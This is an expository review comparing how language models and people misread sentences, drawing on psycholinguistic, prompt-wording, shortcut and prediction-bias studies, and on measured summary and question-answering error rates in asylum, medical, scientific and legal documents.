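A search found no published response from Dentella's group to the 2026 paper. In an earlier dispute about judgments of grammar, three of the group's members argued that applying different standards to people and models overestimates AI performance (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024, *Reply to Hu et al*). This is a fair objection to the result based on Llama's probabilities, since nobody measured anything equivalent in people. It is much weaker against GPT-5's perfect score, which comes from answers to the same questions people were asked.

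The original study therefore remains good evidence that several leading chatbots of 2023 and early 2024 misread simple sentences more often than people who could look back at the text. It no longer supports the general conclusion that language models are insensitive to meaning. GPT-5 may have seen the items in training, since they were public before the later test. Even so, the older models' results can't show that newer models share their weakness.

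Even in early 2024, a strong model could match people on ordinary prose. Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2025), in *Text understanding in GPT-4 versus humans*, gave GPT-4 eleven short stories from a medical comprehension test that is kept private so that patients can't prepare. GPT-4 answered 82 of the 88 yes-or-no questions correctly, and for the other six its answer was that the story didn't settle the question. Its score was 93.2 percent, or 96.6 percent with half a point for each of those six. Forty adults in an earlier study had scored 93.1 percent. Both GPT-4 and the adults did worst on minor details that the story only implied. GPT-4 had the advantage of working from the text, while the adults heard the stories, but the results give no sign of a general inability to draw inferences.

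### Sentences that mislead people

Psychologists have collected many kinds of sentences that people regularly misread. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested seven kinds on people and on 31 models. Four of them are garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into an interpretation that a later word rules out. For example:

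> The chef hired last month worked overtime.

The question is "Did the chef hire someone?" After "The chef hired", a reader naturally assumes that the chef did the hiring, and "last month" fits this. But "worked" follows, and the sentence already seems to have its main verb. To make sense of it, the reader has to go back and take "hired last month" as a description of the chef, whom somebody else hired. The expected answer is no, but a reader who keeps the first interpretation says yes.

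41.7 percent of people answered correctly, while GPT-5 was right 65 percent of the time at low reasoning effort and 94 percent at high effort. Its low-effort score rose to 98 percent when the sentence began "The chef which was hired", so leaving out "which was" caused most of the difficulty.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each of the seven kinds. GPT-5's reasoning can't be turned off, so low effort is the closest setting to no reasoning. The high-effort scores are the low-effort scores plus the reported changes.

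| Sentence and question | Expected answer | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | No | 13.3 | 32 | 87 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? | No | 18.5 | 45 | 81 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. Can you ignore head injuries? | Yes | 28.0 | 83 | 82 |
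| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? | No | 29.7 | 45 | 92 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. Who did the student like? | The teacher | 32.3 | 98 | 98 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. Did the barber climb the mountain? | No | 36.9 | 100 | 99 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | No | 41.7 | 65 | 94 |

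The people had a much harder task than GPT-5. They saw the sentence one word at a time, at two words per second, and could not look back. They then had five seconds to answer, and running out of time counted as an error. The models had the whole sentence and several worked examples of other kinds. Most people with the banker sentence in front of them could surely work out who climbed the mountain. The low human scores therefore measure how well people read at a fixed pace and answer from memory, so they don't show that GPT-5 reads documents better than people do.

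Nested clauses and similar nouns gave people trouble but hardly affected GPT-5, even at low effort. On the four garden-path types, however, its accuracy at low effort averaged 46.8 percent, slightly worse than guessing between yes and no. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that nested sentences mainly strain human memory, while garden-path sentences require a reader to discard a first interpretation. The order of difficulty across the seven sentence types also tended to be closer to the human order for larger models, with a correlation of 0.93 for o4-mini.

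High reasoning effort raised GPT-5's overall score from 65.6 to 88.9 percent, with nearly all of the gain on garden-path sentences. Other models benefited less. OpenAI's o3 gained 8.3 points, and the very small Qwen3 0.6B lost 25.7 points with reasoning on. Amouyal and colleagues tested Google's open Gemma models but not its Gemini models or Anthropic's Claude.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. An easier version of the deer sentence, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted," has no garden path, yet only 19.1 percent of people gave the expected answer, "no." GPT-5 gave it 27 percent of the time at low effort. Both apparently inferred that the man was hunting the deer, which the sentence allows but doesn't state. GPT-5's rise from 32 to 87 percent on the harder version may therefore partly reflect a stricter standard for answering "yes."

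The head injury sentence has the opposite problem. Literally, it means that people can ignore every head injury, but anyone who writes it almost certainly means that people should ignore none. A model that gives the literal answer would pass the test despite misunderstanding the writer.

Judgments of grammar raise the same question about which standard to use. Dentella and colleagues criticized early GPT models for rejecting "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack", which linguists count as grammatical. Rakshit and colleagues asked 120 participants to rate seven new sentences of the kinds used in that criticism. The average rating contradicted the linguists' verdict on six of them. A model that rejects a deeply nested sentence may therefore be wrong by linguists' rules but still judge the sentence much as people do.

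### Sensitivity to wording

People's answers can also change when a question is reworded, as survey researchers have known for decades. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes this and reports similar effects when a language model labels data for business research. Rearranging the clauses of an instruction moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings, while using synonyms moved them by only about 3 points.

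In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) made the same changes to the instructions for people and for five open non-reasoning models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral 7B and Falcon3 7B. Both people and models rated how offensive a text was and identified the emotion in it, and the models also judged politeness and irony. Each model answered 100 times for each combination of text and instruction. In the human study, ten people answered each combination.

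Both people and models changed their answers more when the labels or their format changed. This is expected, because adding steps to a scale or using stronger words makes it a somewhat different question. Typos and reversing the order of the labels affected people less than they affected the models. That difference is better evidence of brittleness, because neither change gives a reader any reason to judge the text differently.

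The comparison is limited because these tasks are partly matters of opinion, so a changed answer isn't necessarily an error. The human figures also include differences between people, while the model figures come from repeated answers by one system. Li, Papay and Klinger chose most of the instructions shown to people by how strongly those instructions had affected the models, which could exaggerate the contrast for the changes that had affected the models most. The models are also smaller and older than the leading commercial ones, which handled paraphrases and padding better in Romanou and colleagues' tests.

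Some researchers had taken models' success at tasks with irrelevant prompts as a sign of unhuman behavior. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* that people reliably ignore irrelevant instructions and do well too.

### Plausibility in Turkish

When grammar allows two readings, people use their knowledge of the world to choose between them. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) tested this with Turkish sentences. In one, "who ran away from reporters" can describe either a fashion model or her bodyguard, but celebrities are more likely than bodyguards to run from reporters.

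In half of the study's 40 such sentences, the description more plausibly applied to the noun in the bodyguard's position, and in the other half to the noun in the fashion model's position. The 86 Turkish speakers whose answers counted chose the bodyguard's position 65.2 percent of the time in the first group and 26.3 percent in the second. Plausibility shifted their choices by 38.9 percentage points, but they still chose the less plausible reading about three times in ten.

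None of the three language models showed a comparable shift. A small Turkish version of GPT-2 favored the bodyguard's position in 30 percent of each group. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, adapted for Turkish, did so in 60 and 50 percent, respectively. Qwen3-30B, tested on only 20 of the sentences, did so in 70 and 90 percent, a 20-point shift in the wrong direction.

This is weak evidence about language models in general. The shifts for DeepSeek and Qwen3 each amount to two sentences, and neither is statistically reliable, although a finer measure of Qwen3's preferences also showed a statistically significant shift in the wrong direction. The tasks also differed, since people answered a question about who had run away, while Karakaş compared the probabilities that the models assigned to two continuations, one for each reading. The models had no chance to reason in writing, and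 Karakaş did not test the strongest systems for Turkish. Choosing the less likely reading of an ambiguous sentence also isn't always a misreading.

### Which failures people share

The table combines these results with the earlier experiments that included people. "Rare in people" means people showed the failure much less than the models in the same study, not that they never showed it.

| Status | Failure | People | Models |
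|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Recommending a walk to the car wash | 28.5% chose to walk | 42 of 53 models did so on a single try in February 2026 |
| Shared | Assuming that someone returned a kiss or hug | More unexpected answers on these questions | The same pattern in Bard and Gemini |
| Shared | Keeping the first reading of a garden-path sentence | 13% to 42% correct, without rereading | GPT-5 averaged 47% at low effort and did much better at high effort |
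| Shared with weaker models | Losing track of nested clauses | 32% correct, without rereading | GPT-5 scored 98%, but many smaller models did much worse |
| Shared | Changing a judgment when the answer labels change | Yes | Yes, in the five open models tested by Li, Papay and Klinger |
| Rare in people | Taking an answer from an irrelevant added sentence | F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 | Average F1 of sixteen systems from 2016 and 2017 fell from 75 to about 47 |
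| Rare in people | Treating shared words as proof that one sentence follows from another | No sign of the rule in crowdworkers' errors | BERT and three other early systems relied on it heavily |
| Rare in people | Changing a judgment because of typos or reversed labels | Smaller changes | Larger changes in the same five open models |
| Disputed | Confusing who did what to whom | 85% to 90% correct with rereading, 73% without | At most 83% in 2023 and early 2024, but perfect scores for o1-mini and GPT-5 |
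| Disputed | Inferring that the man hunted the deer | 19% gave the expected answer to the easier version | GPT-5 gave it 27% of the time at low effort |
| Disputed | Ignoring which reading is more plausible | Choices shifted by 39 points | No reliable shift toward the plausible reading in three models, on a different task |

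## Theories of why language models misread

Language models share some misreadings with people, such as keeping the first interpretation of a garden-path sentence, but others are largely specific to models. Researchers have offered several explanations. A useful explanation has to make testable predictions about which texts a model will get wrong. It should also indicate whether better training will remove the errors.

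### Shortcut learning

Training adjusts a model so that its answers match those in its training examples. The model can learn to use any feature that predicts those answers, even one a competent reader would not rely on. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) cites *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2020) among works warning that high scores may reflect such shortcuts.

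Suppose a clinic trains a model to sort letters by whether they tell the patient to stop or continue taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The model learns to answer "stop" whenever the word "stop" appears. A second clinic, which words its letters differently, then adopts the model. Each clinic has 1,000 letters.

| Wording of the letter | Correct answer | Shortcut's answer | Letters at first clinic | Letters at second clinic |
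|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop taking warfarin on Monday. | Stop | Stop | 480 | 250 |
| Take your last warfarin tablet on Sunday. | Stop | Continue | 20 | 250 |
| Keep taking warfarin. | Continue | Continue | 470 | 100 |
| Do not stop taking warfarin. | Continue | Stop | 30 | 400 |

The shortcut is right on 950 of the first clinic's 1,000 letters. Testing the model on new letters from that clinic would give a score of about 95 percent and would not reveal the problem. At the second clinic, the shortcut is right on only 350 letters. Training did little to prevent this because only 50 of the first clinic's letters contradict the shortcut. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it makes few training errors that would lead it to learn what "do not" or "last tablet" means.

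If a model relies on a shortcut feature, its errors should follow that feature, and its accuracy should fall when the feature stops predicting the answer. BERT showed both patterns in the early tests of word overlap and arguments. In the 2026 distance sweeps, a short distance outweighed the need to bring the car for most of the open models.

The shortcut theory is harder to test on a model trained on a large part of the internet, because researchers can seldom count how often a feature predicted the right answer in the training data. That makes it easy to see an error and then propose a shortcut to explain it. Shortcuts also don't readily explain why random letters before a question change some answers, since the letters don't predict any particular answer.

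Broad training can make models less likely to learn shortcuts. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (Pavlick, 2023) describes work from Pavlick's laboratory suggesting that models favor solutions with a short description. Training on general text often shortens the description of the correct solution, which may make models more likely to learn it instead of the shortcut. This would fit BERT's small advantage on HANS over systems without such training.

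### Pressure from prediction

Thomas McCoy, who had led the HANS study, later looked for a cause in predicting the next word of internet text, the task that takes up most of a language model's training. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that this task leaves a lasting bias. They predict that models will be more accurate when the correct output is a probable piece of text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer regardless of its probability.

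The argument uses Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

*P*(input | output) × *P*(output).

The first term measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. If only one output fits, the first term is zero for all the others and the second has no effect. But a model estimates the fit imperfectly, so several outputs remain possible and the common ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models carry out this calculation, only that their behavior should resemble it.

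One test used a cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns "owl" into "bjy". The correct decoding of one sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose a model's estimates make "bjy" 18 times as likely to stand for "owl" as for "own", but make "own" 1,000 times as likely as "owl" to end that sentence. Together, these estimates favor "own" by about 56 to 1. GPT-4 wrote "own", and it also turned "collaborate with otters" into "collaborate with others".

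McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly with simple instructions and no request for written reasoning. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of sentences taken from a news site, but only 13 percent when the answer was a jumble of words. When putting reversed sentences back in order, it got 97 percent right for probable answers and 53 percent for improbable ones. Both models could spell nearly all of 1,000 test words, so a general inability to spell doesn't explain the errors.

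The jumbled sentences are extreme, but the effect also appeared when only one word of an ordinary sentence was replaced with an unlikely word of similar spelling. Both models wrote the more likely word more often than the correct one. This is strong evidence for the theory, which predicted both that the models would fail and what they would write instead.

The theory also predicts that common tasks will be easier than rare ones of equal complexity. GPT-4 correctly sorted 80 percent of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32 percent into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in a large sample of web text. Ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often in the same sample, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions. A general difficulty with reversing an order would have made sorting numbers in descending order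 harder too.

Reasoning reduced some of these effects but did not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's reasoning model of September 2024, at its default settings. The model decoded 92 percent of the most probable sentences and 47 percent of the least probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, but its gap of 45 points was no smaller than GPT-4's 38. It handled common and rare tasks about equally well until the tasks became harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", it again sorted better in alphabetical than in reverse alphabetical order.

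The same bias appeared in how much the model reasoned. o1-preview formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the rarer second-letter version. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability may affect the reasoning text as the model writes it, or the choice between possible lines of reasoning. They couldn't check because OpenAI hid that text.

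Decoding ciphers is an unusual kind of reading, and these results don't show how often models replace an unusual statement in an ordinary document with a more familiar one. Copying is a closer case, and *Embers of Autoregression* cites a finding that models often corrected a typo when told to repeat the sentence as written. A user may welcome that correction, but the same tendency would be harmful if a letter gave an unusual dose and the model reported the usual one.

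People also predict words as they read, but prediction doesn't explain everything they do. The National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* describes an eye-tracking study that compared readers with forecasts from language models. The forecasts were accurate for how long people paused at an unexpected word when they kept reading forward. But people spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading after the confusing part of a garden-path sentence, while the largest forecast was 29 milliseconds. This suggests that word prediction captures little of how people go back to resolve confusion, though the study doesn't show that models misread these sentences.

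### Form without meaning

In *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller made the more sweeping argument that predicting words "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what its speaker intends to communicate, and they argue that a model trained only on text is given the language but not the intentions.

*The Singleton Fallacy* (Sahlgren and Carlsson, 2021) describes the thought experiment behind this argument. A highly intelligent octopus intercepts messages between two people, learns their patterns, and begins to answer in place of one of them. Its replies seem sensible until the other person asks how to make a weapon from some sticks to use against a bear. The octopus has no experience of sticks or bears, so it can't help. The earlier conversation had worked only because the person receiving the replies gave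 them meaning.

Sahlgren and Carlsson object that the octopus example confuses learning from text with lacking knowledge of a subject. Most people have never fought a bear either, and their advice might be just as poor. The octopus could also reply that it had no idea, which would be a meaningful answer. They add that if intentions affect what people write, a model can learn those effects from the writing.

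More broadly, they object that "understanding" covers several abilities, such as knowing how words fit together, knowing what they refer to, and recognizing what a speaker wants. A system can have each ability to a different degree. If recognizing intentions were the whole of understanding, a simple program that books restaurant tables from a fixed list of requests would understand more than a model that does well on reading tests. They also argue that a lack of "real" understanding wouldn't matter if it never affected behavior. Even if that is true, it doesn't apply to misreadings, which do affect behavior.

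Pavlick questions whether meaning has to come from communication. On one established view, a word gets its meaning mainly from its role in thought, including its connections with other words. Someone can invent a symbol for a private calculation and mean something by it without intending to communicate it. Even if words must connect to the world, the connection can pass through other people. Pavlick's readers can refer to her grandmother Jean without having met her, because Pavlick has met her. A model that learns from people's writing might inherit these connections too.

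Experiments give this reply some support. Pavlick's group gave language models the names and numerical color values of the primary and secondary colors and 54 shades of pink and red. The largest models could then identify distant colors such as navy much better than chance, though far from perfectly. This suggests that they had learned something from text about how colors relate to one another, but it doesn't show that they could apply such knowledge reliably while reading.

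If Bender and Koller are right, models should make errors when an answer depends on a physical fact that the text leaves unstated. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, discuss a possible case. A person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". If the bag is opaque, she will probably expect chocolate, but if it is transparent, she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often missed this difference. Later work found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated the physical implication, in this case that the person could see inside the bag.

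This fits the idea that models lack experience of the world, but it also fits a failure to use knowledge they have. People write a great deal about transparent things, and Li and colleagues likewise found that stating a hidden fact helped some models on their minimal pairs. Many of the strongest current models also learn from images or sound, so the argument about training on text alone no longer strictly applies to them.

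### Missing composition

A reader who understands "Jo loves Sam" can also understand "Sam loves Jo", because both sentences combine the same parts in different roles. The meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how grammar combines them, which linguists call compositionality. Critics have argued since the 1980s that neural networks, the kind of system behind today's language models, lack the ability to combine meanings this way. Dentella and colleagues suggested that lacking this ability might explain why the chatbots they tested made errors about who did what to whom.

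A system without this ability should fail when familiar words appear in new combinations. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews tests in which networks learned short commands such as "jump twice" and then had to carry out longer ones. Early networks did much worse on the new combinations. Later ones reached high accuracy after researchers changed their design, gave them more varied examples or trained them on many related tasks. The ability therefore doesn't come automatically, but the basic type of network doesn't rule it out.

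Language models also keep track of grammatical structure. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". BERT chose the right verb form almost every time, even with several nouns in between. Pavlick describes experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of a word made the model treat a noun as a verb. This is stronger evidence than a high score, because it indicates that the model used the grammatical information.

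Language models' failures on nested clauses may partly reflect how the models were tested. Millière reports that GPT-2 XL handled short nested clauses almost perfectly but fell below chance on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...". The people in the comparison had received training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Lampinen gave a larger model, Chinchilla, a few examples first, it did better than the people even on the hardest sentences. The people had been close to chance the first few times they saw those sentences.

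Tracking grammar is only part of working out what a sentence means. BERT had apparently learned which word was the subject and which was the object, yet on HANS it still accepted sentences with the two reversed. Pavlick acknowledged in 2023 that researchers had not yet shown that models contain general mechanisms for logical inference, or for assigning any word to any role. Keller and Eisenmann describe a promising result from 2025, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and internally went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The model was combining two facts, which is related to, but different from, combining the parts of a sentence.

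The evidence therefore counts against the claim that models can't combine meanings at all. The weaker claim that they can, but don't do so reliably, fits both their successes and their errors, though it is much harder to disprove.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues describe a different problem, in which a model can define a concept correctly and then misapply it. GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that it didn't. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly looked real from outside.

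They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation of a concept, which separates valid definitions and examples from invalid ones, and let *f* be a person's own interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that no one with any of these misunderstandings could answer entirely correctly. So if a person's *f* matches *f*\* on the keystone, it must match everywhere.

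Someone who mistakenly thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will give the wrong definition and also write faulty haiku, so asking for the definition exposes the mistake. A model might give the correct definition and still accept poems with eight syllables in the middle line. If no person who knows the definition makes that mistake, people writing exams for humans have no reason to test for it. The model's high score on such an exam would still predict its results on similar questions, but not how well it could use the concept elsewhere.

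To measure the gap, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40 percent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40 percent of those that asked them to edit one. They were wrong about whether an example was valid about 28 percent of the time, reported as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

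DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in this test, was no better overall at using the concepts. Reasoning models were more consistent in a separate test, in which each model wrote an example and then judged it. On a scale from 0 for perfect consistency to 1 for guessing, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and o3-mini 0.03, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o. A model can be consistently wrong, so this result doesn't settle whether reasoning helps it apply concepts.

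The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give people the same tasks. Students can memorize a definition and misuse it, so a correct definition alone may be a poor test of understanding. Requiring some correct classifications as well led to only modest improvement on further questions, which partly answers this objection.

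The formal definition is also very strict, since a single wrong answer outside the keystone counts as potemkin understanding. Keller and Eisenmann argue against treating mental abilities as all or nothing, partly because these abilities vary among people too. The size and pattern of the gap are more informative than whether one exists. The study also doesn't explain what causes the gap. The pressure to predict likely text is one possible cause, because standard definitions are common on the internet and a correct new example may be improbable text.

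### Which errors better training should remove

If shortcuts cause these errors, the errors should fade where training includes enough examples that contradict the shortcut, as BERT's did on HANS, and persist elsewhere. Improvement would then be uneven across models and tasks. The July 2026 minimal-pair results fit this, since only some models still made the car wash error.

The bias that comes from learning to predict text should weaken as models become more certain of what their input implies. Where they remain uncertain, their errors should still lean toward familiar wording. McCoy and colleagues suggest that passing suitable tasks to ordinary computer code might avoid the bias, but code can't take over tasks such as reading a letter.

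The strict claims about meaning and composition imply that more text will never be enough. GPT-5's perfect score on the puzzles about who did what to whom is evidence against a complete lack of composition, although the puzzles were already public. The score doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because in their view a system could answer correctly without grasping meaning. For the same reason, their argument gives little basis for predicting how often a model will misread.

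If a model has Potemkin understanding, its errors could either fade or persist, and rising scores on exams written for people can't show which is happening. Testers therefore also have to check whether the model can use the concepts it can explain.

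## Measured error rates on medical, legal, news and government documents

Theories can predict which texts a model is likely to misread, but not how often it misreads the documents that hospitals, newsrooms and government offices use. Measuring that requires people to decide what counts as an error, check each answer against its source and count the errors. Studies that have done this report error rates from under 10 percent to more than half, partly because they count different things.

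### Asylum interviews

The UK Home Office decides asylum claims partly based on interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. In 2024 it tested a tool that uses a language model to summarize the transcripts. According to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, the model was a version of GPT-4. Officials could use the summary to refresh their memory of a case but could not decide the claim from it alone.

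The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials. Technical specialists checked every AI summary before an official used it, and withdrew the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation doesn't give the number of summaries, but officials using the tool logged 334 cases. If each logged case had about one summary, the specialists withdrew about 30.

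The 9 percent includes both summaries that contradict the transcript, for example by giving the wrong year for an arrest, and summaries that leave out something important, such as the arrest itself. Every summary leaves things out, so whether an omission counts as an error depends on what the specialists thought mattered to the claim. The Home Office reported no similar check of the notes officials make when they read a transcript themselves, so the trial can't show whether people would have done better.

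Officials with summaries spent 23 minutes less on each transcript than a comparison group, a saving of 32 percent. That implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The officials logged their own times, and the figure doesn't include the time specialists spent checking the summaries first. The real saving would be smaller if the Home Office kept that check, but without it officials would also receive the faulty summaries.

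Quality reviewers examined a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar proportion in each. They didn't attribute any of the failed decisions to the tool. These results are reassuring for decisions made with summaries that had passed the check, but they provide little evidence about the other 9 percent, because the Home Office had handled those cases in the usual way.

Only 26 officials answered the survey after the first trial. Six of them (23 percent) were not fully confident in the summaries, and 11 thought the summaries gave the right amount of information. The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers had left that feature out to keep the trial simple. Some officials said the omission was why they had saved little time.

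The Home Office also tested a search assistant that summarizes its policy notes on applicants' home countries. It saved officials an average of 37 minutes per case, and 79 percent of the 39 people who answered a survey were confident that it represented the notes accurately. But the evaluation did not check the assistant's answers against the notes, so it gives no error rate.

It is unclear how widely the tools have since been adopted. In a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the government said it had not yet rolled out the summary tool. But the Home Office is using both tools, according to a legal opinion described by EIN, an immigration-law information service. The two statements may refer to different dates.

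### Summaries that broaden a finding

A summary can get every number right and still misstate a text by broadening its conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this error in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals, and some also summarized 100 full medical articles. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024, and Peters and Chin-Yee tested the six newer ones in March 2025.

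They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader. The table gives a shortened example of each.

| Change | Original abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From particular patients to a general claim | Among patients having a hip or knee operation, more developed blood clots on aspirin than on enoxaparin. | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations. |
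| From past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more early heartbeats. | Drinking caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats. |
| From a finding to a recommendation | The results support the use of the Mediterranean diet. | Doctors should consider the Mediterranean diet as a preferred approach. |

Few readers would call the sentence about coffee a misreading, but other changes were more serious. One abstract concluded that dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug an "effective and safe treatment option" for them, although the conclusion didn't mention safety. Peters and Chin-Yee assessed only whether the broader claims went beyond the original, not whether they were justified.

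Some models received three different instructions. One asked for a summary, another told the model to work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows, for each newer model, how many of the 100 medical abstracts it summarized with a broad conclusion that the original did not have.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
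|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

These figures slightly understate the tendency. Twenty of the abstracts already had a broad conclusion, so a summary could introduce one in only the other 80. With the simple request, Llama 3.3 70B did so in 89 percent of those 80 and ChatGPT-4o in 60 percent.

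Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the study. Most models got worse, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have prompted it, much as people tend to think of something when told not to, but they did not test this explanation.

The main error measure is the number of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the number of originals with one. For ChatGPT-4o this net figure was 45, because the model broadened 48 conclusions and narrowed 3. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a model can make many errors and still have a net figure near zero. Claude 2, one of the older models, broadened the conclusions of 10 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed those of 13, for a net figure of −3.

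The evidence that newer models do worse is mixed, although Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that they tended to. Llama shows the clearest decline. Its net figure on the medical abstracts rose from 31 for version 2 to 69 for version 3.3, with the same request and settings. With the simple request, however, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 had net figures of 26 and 21, lower than the 30 for the older GPT-4 Turbo. The developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

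For the comparison with professionals, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized 100 medical articles that experts had already summarized for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of containing such conclusions were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'.

The ratio of 4.85 compares odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) when *p* is the share of summaries with a broad conclusion, so broad conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common in the models' summaries as in the experts'. For example, if the experts' share was 20 percent, their odds were 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21 for the models, or a share of 55 percent, which is less than three times as high. The ratio also combines models that differed widely. In the regression results, GPT-4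 Turbo's odds were about twice the experts', ChatGPT-4o's were 17 times and DeepSeek's were 29 times.

The comparison doesn't extend to all human writers or all models. Specialists write Journal Watch for other specialists, and a university press office might exaggerate more. Peters and Chin-Yee also left out Claude, whose summaries of abstracts were not significantly more likely than the originals to contain broad conclusions.

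Peters and Chin-Yee also quote earlier research on clinical texts in which models adapted to the task, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, produced summaries "preferable to human summaries in terms of completeness and correctness". The two results are compatible because a summary can score well on completeness by including every important finding, yet still state the conclusion too broadly.

### Medical questions without the expected answer

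Language models score very highly on medical exam questions, but they may be picking the most familiar answer without working through the case. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by removing the familiar answer. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option ("Reassurance", in one question) with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was correct, which left 68 usable questions.

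Six models answered both versions in March and April 2025, with an instruction to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models.

| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
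| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models lost much less than the others, though with 68 questions the size of each drop is uncertain. For DeepSeek-R1, the 95 percent interval runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models rely on familiar answer patterns. That is plausible, but the new questions may also be harder. A test-taker who can no longer recognize the right treatment has to reject every other option, and one of those may look acceptable. No doctors or students took the test, so it is unclear how much people's accuracy would drop.

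The answer key is also a problem, because "None of the other answers" was correct in all 68 altered questions. As with the car wash question on its own, a model could score 100 percent by always giving the same answer, and a model that avoided such options would fail. Adding questions where "None of the other answers" is wrong would show whether a model had assessed the medical options or only avoided the unusual one.

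Even then, a wrong answer might come from poor medical knowledge or reasoning rather than from misreading the case. The results are better evidence that a high exam score can be fragile than evidence about how often models misread patients' records.

### Legal research tools

A common worry in law is that a model will invent a judgment. A research tool that searches a legal database before answering should reduce that risk, but it can still cite a real judgment for a rule that the judgment doesn't contain, which is a misreading if the tool had the judgment's text.

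*Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested GPT-4 and three commercial legal research tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research from Thomson Reuters. The researchers wrote and registered more than 200 legal research questions in advance, then read the answers themselves to check whether each was accurate and whether its sources supported it.

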